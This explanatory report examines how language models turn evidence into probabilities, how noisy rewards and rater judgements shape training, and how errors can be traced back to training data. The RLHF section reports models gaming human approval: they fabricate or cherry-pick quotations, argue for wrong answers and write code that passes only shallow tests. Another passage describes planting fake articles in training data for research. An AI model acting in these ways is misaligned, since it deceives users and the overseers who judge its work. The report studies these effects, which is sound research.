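*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models have the same difficulty turning evidence into probabilities. Its test, EDB-Bio, has about 96,000 hypotheses, each already tested directly by an experiment. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result of the direct test, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

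The hypotheses come from three fields of biology. Some are about whether a drug makes a gene more or less active in a type of cancer cell. Others are about whether cancer cells depend on a particular gene, which researchers test by disabling the gene with the editing tool CRISPR. The rest are about links between genetic variants and human traits. In each field, Igoe and colleagues arranged for half of the hypotheses to be true.

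GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Hypotheses turned out to be true more often than the models' probabilities implied. Low probabilities might be sensible outside the test, because most drugs probably don't affect most genes. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

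The same models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a number, β, that compares the change in a model's stated odds with the change that the outcomes justified. A β of 1 is ideal, and lower values mean the model overreacts more. The open model Qwen3 had a β of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first. If it moved from 50% to 80% after seeing a result, it should have moved only to about 54%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better but still overreacted. A model can therefore rate hypotheses as too unlikely overall and still overreact to one striking experiment.

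Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0, using proper scoring rules as the reward or training target. After this training on outcomes, the best version outperformed the much larger commercial models, with a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. It still overreacted, with a β of 0.41. Another version, trained to output its probability directly, had a β of 0.89 but ranked hypotheses less well.

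The comparison gave Ibis0 an advantage. The researchers, most of whom work at Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI for research, built both the test and the winning model. They trained Ibis0 on 32,000 hypotheses with known answers in each field, while the commercial models had no such training. The commercial models' training data may have included some of the answers, because the test was made from public databases, but if so, this didn't help them enough to get a good Brier score.

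When researchers trained Ibis0 on two fields and tested it on the third, it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Its probabilities were still roughly calibrated, but this may be only because half the hypotheses in every field were true. Training a model on cancer genes is therefore unlikely to teach it which nutrition studies are reliable.

The evidence in EDB-Bio is also tidier than published literature because each result is a short summary with numbers from a known type of experiment. The model doesn't have to detect that researchers measured ten outcomes and reported one, or that participants misremembered what they ate. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the same method could test how models respond to missing details or conflicts of interest, but they have not tried it.

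### Why mathematics and code are different

Recent models are very good at mathematics and coding, even though the web contains plenty of wrong mathematics and broken code. This is largely due to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method described earlier in which a computer checks the answers.

In a widely used version, the model writes a group of solutions to one problem. Each gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the software then calculates:

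advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. After many rounds, the right answer can become the model's usual one, even if the pretraining text made a wrong answer three times as common. Pretraining still matters, because if no solution is right, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

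### How accurate must the answer key be?

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, improved substantially even when its training rewards were random or incorrect. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, a model trained on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. If this were generally true, the lack of reliable answers in nutrition would matter much less.

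Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 random answers from the supposedly wrong answer key and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the software had not recognised a right answer written in a different format. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and other tools, they removed 16.4% of the data.

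When Zhu and Kang trained the same model on the remaining answers, which were wrong, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than when they trained it on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training it on random numbers as answers made it worse than before training. The loss in accuracy also grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

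Papers also disagree about whether the model improved because it had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 problems, and that on a new set of problems only correct rewards produced consistent gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts that problems from tests like MATH-500 have leaked into training data, but attributes gains from random rewards to a side effect of the training method, which makes a model more confident in answers it already favours. On either account, the wrong rewards brought out something the model had learned in pretraining rather than teaching it new mathematics.

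Models can tolerate some errors in their training data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers used in training with the model's most common wrong answers. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, most models did nearly as well as when all were correct. With 70% wrong, Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. But with 50% wrong, Llama models got worse on both subjects, and Qwen models got worse on problems about graphs. It is hard to predict from these results how many errors a model would tolerate in a new subject.

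To train a model towards right answers, a reward needs to favour them on average. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.5 more on average, so training still favours it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this difference, J, to measure how much better a checker is than guessing. If J is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers earn more.

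A checker that does well on average can still have a negative J on particular questions. Suppose raters judge most nutrition answers correctly but all share one false belief about eggs. They will reward the false answer every time, and training will teach the model to give it. As with errors in pretraining text, scattered mistakes by raters should mostly cancel out, but the model will learn the mistakes they share. *Rate or Fate?* warns that using AI models as raters can introduce this kind of systematic bias.

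*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to correct for a checker's errors. If developers know how often the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, they can adjust the rewards to match, on average, those a perfect checker would give. But when Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections with half of the answers wrong, it did about as well as no correction. The method assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but real errors cluster on particular ones. Developers also don't know the error rate for the egg question.

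Zhu and Kang found that ordinary human mistakes do similar damage. They examined 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. In this task, a careful colleague can find and fix the errors. Nutrition researchers can't correct examples this way if the right answers are unknown.

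### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model might also improve on poor labels if it has already learned more about the subject than the people or models that wrote them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained stronger models on labels produced by weaker ones. The stronger models usually did better than the weaker ones, though not as well as they would have with correct labels. Burns and colleagues think the labels show the stronger model which task to do, and that it can then use what it learned earlier. They also tried rewarding the stronger model for making confident predictions when it disagreed with the weaker one.

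A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that this works only if the weaker teacher is reasonably accurate and well calibrated. If the stronger model trains on the teacher's labels for too long, it starts to copy the teacher's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the stronger model beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree.

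In these experiments, the strong model had usually encountered the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and the researchers could check its answers against correct labels. A model could similarly have learned enough statistics to doubt a small psychology study that its raters believe, but it could not have learned whether eating an egg a day harms the heart if no one has found out. If it disagreed with its raters about eggs, nobody could tell whether the model or the raters were right.

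### Rewarding answers that sound right

When developers can't check an answer automatically, they often reward what people prefer. They collect human judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers more accurate or only more convincing. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

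In one test by Wen and colleagues, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had already established which answer was right. Other people then had three minutes to decide, using the passage and the model's argument. In a second test, people had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

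After preference training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points on the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the reading questions, depending on which judgements the reward came from. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment. On programs that it got wrong both times, approval rose by 18.3 points.

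The models had become better at defending mistakes. They chose quotations selectively or made them up, and built arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs were more difficult to read, and passed the simple tests people usually wrote but failed harder ones. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but they were rewarded when people approved of their answers, and these habits won approval.

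The largest rise in false approval on the reading questions came from a reward based on judgements made without a time limit, so more careful raters may not solve the problem. The people who later judged the answers did have a time limit, and more time might have helped them. The models were also small by current standards, at about 7 billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller in today's chatbots.

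Raters can't look up the correct answer to a question about diet, however much time they have. They can check whether an answer cites real studies and describes them fairly, which would discourage invented evidence, but not whether the studies are right. A confident summary of three positive trials may then be rated higher than an accurate statement that the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, especially if the rater has heard the positive claim before.

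Developers could instead reward models for predicting the results of new studies, as Igoe and colleagues did. Raters wouldn't need to know the answers in advance, but somebody would have to run the studies. Ibis0 learned from 32,000 tested hypotheses in each field, while SCORE, which involved 865 researchers, ran replications of 274 claims.

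## How can an error be traced to the training data?

Suppose a chatbot says that a herbal supplement improves memory, although good trials have found that it doesn't. The model may have learned the claim from a false source in training. But the chatbot may instead have retrieved a false page, guessed, agreed with a user who already believed the claim, or picked up a habit of sounding positive in post-training. A tester can begin to separate these explanations by asking the question under different conditions:

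| Explanation | What to try | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| False source learned in training | Ask many times with search off, in varied and neutral words | The same wrong answer keeps coming back |
| False source retrieved | Switch search off | The wrong answer disappears |
| Guess | Repeat the question at temperature 1 | The wrong answers differ from one another |
| Agreement with the user | Ask neutrally, then with the opposite slant | The answer follows the user's slant |
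| Fault of post-training | Test the base model on the same claim | The base model favours the right answer |

These results are evidence of where an error came from, but they don't prove it. A model that has no information about a man with an Italian name may give Italy as his birthplace every time, so a consistent answer can still be a guess. The explanations can also combine. A model may have learned a false claim weakly in training and repeat it only when the user seems to expect it.

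### Training with and without the suspect documents

The strongest test is to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the suspect documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of retraining as the ground truth for checking methods that need less computation. Alber and colleagues' experiments with fake medical articles used the same basic design but added false text instead of removing it.

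Suppose the model trained with the suspect papers gets 12% of 200 questions wrong, and the model trained without them gets 12% − 5% = 7% of another 200 wrong. That is 24 errors against 14. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one set of questions to another, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 0.029

The difference of 5 percentage points is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. Statistical significance requires about 2, so this result is inconclusive. With 1,000 questions for each model, the standard error shrinks to 1.3 points, and the same difference is 3.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 5,000 tries.

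Giving both models the same questions can make a small test more informative. Suppose the second model's 14 errors all fall on questions that the first model also got wrong. The two models then disagree on ten questions, and the model trained on the suspect papers is wrong on all ten. If each model were equally likely to be the wrong one in any disagreement, the same model would be wrong on all ten only about once in 500 tries.

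This arithmetic doesn't account for the randomness of training. Two models trained on identical text will disagree on some questions if they start from different random parameters or see the documents in a different order. To measure the effect of removing single passages, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model from 50 different random seeds. Each seed was used to train the model once on the full text and once without each of 50 chosen passages, which took 2,550 training runs. The full text had only 1,024 passages, and repeating this experiment with a commercial model wouldn't be feasible.

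If removing the documents changes nothing, the model may have learned the same thing from other documents. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned the pattern, because related phrases remained. Similarly, if a researcher removed the three positive papers on the memory supplement but left the news stories and advertisements that repeat their conclusions, the models trained with and without the papers would both give the wrong answer, even though the papers were the original source of the error. The researcher has to remove the retellings too, and replace everything removed with an equal amount of unrelated text so that both models get the same amount of training.

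### Planting invented facts

Researchers who plant an invented fact in the training data know exactly where a model could have learned it, because the fact appears nowhere else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught an open model with 4 billion parameters about invented functions that each return one fixed value for any number, then tested it with questions phrased unlike any of the training documents.

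A looser version of this method uses real facts. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test that uses only questions a model answers correctly after further training on a set of Wikipedia abstracts, but not before. The model may still have partly learned some of the answers during pretraining.

Planting invented facts in training data can show how a model could inherit an error, but not where an existing error came from. The method is useful for studying fields with weak evidence because the researcher decides what is true. To test the effect of publication bias, for example, a researcher could invent two supplements and write twenty studies of each, three positive and seventeen null. The training text would include all twenty studies of one supplement but only the three positive studies of the other. If the model recommends the supplement with the missing studies more strongly, and still does so when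 the researcher swaps the two names and trains again, the missing null results probably caused the difference.

An invented supplement is an easy case because no other text contradicts the papers planted about it. A researcher who plants such papers should keep them off the public web, because other scientists may cite them, as happened with the openly fake preprints about bixonimania.

### Scoring each document's influence

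Most developers can't afford to retrain a model for every error, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate what retraining would show. These are called data attribution methods, and the best known uses influence functions. An influence function estimates how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had been missing from its training text:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

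Here g is a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter. Each number measures how much a tiny change in that parameter improves or worsens the model's prediction of the text. If the gradients for the document and the answer point in similar directions, training on the document made the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). A document with the gradient (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so it supported the answer. A document with the gradient (−2, 1) scores −3, so it worked against the answer. The Hessian, H, corrects for how strongly the rest of the training text constrains each parameter. If that text constrains the first parameter four times as strongly as the second, the first document's score falls from 3 to 2/4 + 1 = 1.5.

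For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would contain 64 billion billion numbers, so every practical method approximates it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. This let them search all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned from. They had to compute a gradient for every passage, but could reuse the compressed versions for any number of questions.

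Chang and colleagues checked their method by training the model for one more step on each passage the method ranked highly and measuring whether the right answer became more probable. Their method found more influential passages than BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. But BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of the influential passages taught the model something general, such as which answers are common for that type of question. For larger models, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

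An error can be hard to trace when a model has generalized from many documents rather than repeated a false claim from one of them. For example, a model may generate the false claim that an obscure supplement improves memory because it was trained on reports that dozens of others do. The documents that most influenced this output might never mention the obscure supplement, and each might describe its own study accurately.

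Influence functions also rest on assumptions that language models usually violate, such as that training continued until no small change to the parameters could improve the fit. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested influence functions against retraining. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether three influence methods could find those sentences. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of larger models (7 and 35 billion parameters) in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

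Repeated claims are especially hard to trace. If a hundred papers repeat one faulty study, removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, so each may get a low score even though together they caused the error. Yu and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of documents that taught each invented fact from 1 to 50. The share of the right documents found by TRAK, a widely used method, fell from about 90% to less than 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, another method, fell from 70% to 45%. When they added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

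Tracing methods miss some of the right documents partly because a model learns little from a word it already expects. The usual calculation gives a word that the model predicts with 99% probability only a hundredth of the weight it would otherwise get, even if that word states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this reduction and scored each document by its few most relevant words instead of averaging over the whole text. The methods then found between 35 and 72 percentage points more of the right documents. The test used short invented facts taught to an existing model, so it isn't clear how well the changes would work on a real literature.

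Different attribution methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A supplement company might do this to blame a competitor's website. Running several methods and reporting all the results would make such a choice harder to hide.

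### Searching for matching text

Word-for-word matching takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace*, the tool introduced earlier for Olmo models, searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer on average. It runs on one ordinary server without graphics processors, though its index fills 40 terabytes of fast storage. The search is fast because the developers sorted the training text in advance, as a dictionary sorts words. From each position in an answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training text. It then keeps the longest and most unusual runs and shows up to ten documents containing each.

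A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and *OLMoTrace* warns against reading the results this way. Thousands of pages may contain the words "improves memory in healthy adults", and the model would probably have written them without any one of those pages. The matching page might even be an article that quotes the claim to reject it. A match on a phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy" is stronger evidence, because nobody would write it without copying a mistake.

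A document may also be the source of an error even if its text doesn't match the model's output, because a model can learn a claim from one page and express it in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with computer code. When researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace performed much worse than another method on passages of more than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match.

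### Testing a model from outside

Because the training data of most commercial models is secret, outside researchers usually have to rely on weaker tests, such as comparing a model trained before a claim appeared with one trained afterwards. Snoswell and colleagues made a similar comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But GPT-3 was also far larger, and a larger model may reproduce a rare phrase that a smaller one was trained on but did not retain.

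Including similar false claims that received no new coverage helps to account for other differences between an older model and a later one. Suppose the older model endorses a new false claim in 20% of its answers and the later model does so in 60%. If the rate for comparable claims with no new coverage rises from 20% to 45%, about 25 of the 40 points would have occurred anyway, and the new text might explain the other 15. The older model's answers are essential because a model may favour a false claim before it has read anything about it, as Slocum and colleagues found.

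The easiest test is to ask the same question repeatedly with search on and with it off. If a chatbot answers wrongly 18 times in 20 with search and once in 20 without it, the pages it retrieved are the likely cause. If it answers wrongly 18 times with search and 17 times without, they probably aren't. The tester should check the software's search records, because the chatbot may be wrong about whether it looked anything up. This test can rule out retrieval, but it can't show whether the chatbot learned a falsehood from its training data, guesses the same way each time, or picked up the error in post-training.

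### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Researchers have also tried to build tests made up entirely of inherited errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the "imitative falsehood", a false answer that a model is likely to give because people often write it. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and superstition. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

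The best model Lin and colleagues tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. We would expect this if larger models are better at imitating text, including its mistakes. Some of the smaller models' advantage came from uninformative answers, because an irrelevant answer or "No comment" counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse on multiple-choice questions.

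Lin and colleagues then tested whether odd wording, rather than the training data, caused the false answers. They had written some of the questions by trial and error against the largest GPT-3, so those questions might have used wording that the model handled badly. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. The wording was therefore probably not the main cause, though they did not search the training data for the false answers.

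The pattern did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, posted in January 2025 by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Larger base models also seem to do better than smaller ones, at least on some versions of the test. But base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training removes many of these errors. TruthfulQA covers famous misconceptions, so developers can find the right answers and train models to give them. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so recent models may simply have learned them.

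The test itself has flaws. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options often repeated the same claim in different words, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. To prevent this, the creators released a version with one true and one false answer, and found that models ranked similarly on both. Comparing a single pair has the weakness described earlier, and these pairs contain other clues. For *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple program that used only features such as length, hedging and negation. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. According to the paper's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

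Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer to a question about a myth. They also cite a small language model that scored 83% after others trained it to choose between the answers without seeing the questions. That model could have used real knowledge, since "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" can be recognised as false without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that a model may not use such shortcuts when it can also see the question. Still, a high score is weak evidence that a model rejects falsehoods. Namjoo and colleagues found even stronger clues of this kind in MedHallu, a test for invented medical conclusions.

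### Stable beliefs and conflicting evidence

A model's answers to related questions may show whether it has learned a claim or only one sentence about it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked four open models about 2,000 facts, along with about eight related questions for each. They combined the results in a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief:

score = p(main answer right) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ]^(1/m)

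Each p is the share of repeated attempts that a model got right, and m is the number of related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but gets four related ones right 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, its score is about 0.55.

Xu and colleagues then tried to mislead the models, for example by showing them other AI agents that all gave the same wrong answer. They included only facts that a model had already answered correctly in all 30 attempts. For Qwen2.5, accuracy fell by 16.0% on the facts with the highest consistency scores and by 25.7% on those with the lowest. In a pilot study with Qwen3, misleading text cut accuracy on 995 such facts from 100% to 33.8%. A chatbot can therefore give a wrong answer after a search even if it learned the right one in training.

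The right answer was known for each of these facts, and the score measures how firmly a model holds it. A tester could adapt the method to errors by asking about the consequences of a false claim. A model that has absorbed the idea that a supplement improves memory should also recommend it to a student before an exam and predict that a new trial will succeed. A model that is guessing is less likely to be consistent. Consistency is not evidence that a claim is true, because a coherent false theory also gives consistent answers.

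Another kind of test checks whether disagreement among the sources is mentioned in an answer. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each answer into separate claims and label whether each retrieved document supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to each claim. The first measure is the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. The second is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over all claims. Lower scores are better on both. Suppose an answer makes four claims. Two have only supporting documents, one has three supporting and one contradicting, and one has two of each. The first measure is 2/4 = 0.50, and the second is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.50)/4 ≈ 0.19. Mentioning the disagreement can lower the score, because a document counts as support if it agrees with any part of a claim.

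Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting documents on 100 disputed questions and asked for short reports. About half of the claims in the reports ignored a conflict. Telling the models to hedge and present both sides made little difference. Under the most detailed instructions, the share of claims that ignored a conflict fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3. The scoring may have inflated these figures, because it can count "study A found a benefit, but study B did not" as two one-sided claims.

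*ConflictScore* gives every document equal weight, so an anonymous blog counts as much as a large trial. It also measures how a model handles documents in its prompt, not what it learned in training. The score cannot detect publication bias. If journals published only the three positive papers on the memory supplement, the documents would not conflict, and a confident recommendation would get a perfect score of zero.

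### What counts as the right answer?

Even on ordinary questions, the answer key may be wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their method disagreed with the human labels and attributed 28 to bad labels, such as answers that had gone out of date. On a disputed scientific question, there may be no correct key to compare with. A tester has four main substitutes:

| Reference answer | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
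|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Popular myths and outdated advice | Mistakes that experts took from the same papers |
| Systematic review | Confidence that the published studies don't justify | The effect of studies that nobody published |
| Later replications | Findings that don't hold up in new data | The truth about claims that nobody has retested, or small effects that the replications missed |
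| Unpublished outcomes of experiments | Whether a model can predict results it has never read | Bias that the new experiments share with the old ones |

A model's measured error rate can change greatly depending on whether its answers are checked against expert consensus or replications. Suppose a model endorses all 100 claims in a psychology textbook. Experts accept 90 of them, and careful replications confirm only 50, all among those 90. The model's error rate is 10% against the experts and 50% against the replications. Errors inherited from the literature are most likely to be among the 40 claims that experts accept but replications don't confirm, though some of those claims may still be true. A test based on consensus would count all 40 as correct.

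Systematic reviews are most useful for checking whether a chatbot's confidence matches the evidence. If a review rates the evidence for a treatment as very uncertain, a chatbot that says the treatment "works" has overstated that evidence, whether or not the treatment turns out to work. The best way to guard against memorised answers is to test the chatbot on outcomes that haven't been published yet. A tester can ask it for the probability of each result before publication and compute a Brier score afterwards.

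A tester can trace an answer to its training data without knowing whether the answer is true. If a model recommends an egg a day only when its training text includes a certain group of papers, those papers caused the recommendation, whether or not eggs harm the heart. The tester needs a reference answer only to judge whether the recommendation is an error.

### Auditing one claim: ego depletion

Ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, is a good claim to audit because many studies reported the effect but a famous attempt to replicate it failed. The auditor should write down the reference answer before testing any model. A reasonable one is that early studies reported the effect, large replications have found little support for it, and researchers still dispute whether it occurs in some circumstances. Presenting ego depletion as established counts as an error, and so does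 claiming that nobody ever found evidence for it.

The auditor then writes neutral questions about the claim and its consequences. Some should use the term "ego depletion", and others should ask for practical advice, such as whether to make difficult decisions in the morning before willpower runs out. A few additional questions should lean towards each side, to measure how much the system agrees with the user. The auditor also needs comparison claims. One could be a finding that has replicated many times, such as the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. Another should be a finding that failed to replicate but attracted little attention.

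Next, the auditor asks every question repeatedly with search off and then with search on. If the model errs only with search on, the auditor should examine the retrieved pages. If it errs in both conditions, the auditor should test an open model such as Olmo 3 before and after post-training. The auditor can also search the open model's training text for documents about ego depletion and sort them by whether they mention the failed replications. Influence methods may find relevant documents that never use the term.

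If the error is already present in the base model, the auditor can train small models from scratch with and without the papers that support ego depletion and the articles that repeat them. Asking 1,000 versions of the question would be a weaker test than the earlier example with 1,000 questions, because answers about one claim tend to be right or wrong together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the thousand answers would provide about as much information as three independent ones. Repeating the training is more useful than adding versions of the question. Suppose the auditor trains five models with the documents and five without. If the documents had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five models trained with them would endorse ego depletion more often than any of the other five.

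Such a result would show that small models can inherit the error from those documents, and would make it likely that a larger model trained on them did too. If both groups of models give answers supporting ego depletion equally often, the error may come from other text, such as self-help books that compare willpower to a muscle. The auditor would then have to remove that text as well and retrain the models.

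The model might describe the failed replication correctly when asked about ego depletion by name, but still advise people to save their willpower for the afternoon. It would then have learned about the controversy without applying it to its advice. If the model makes no errors about ego depletion, the auditor should look at the finding whose failure attracted little attention, because the training data probably contains much less text correcting it.
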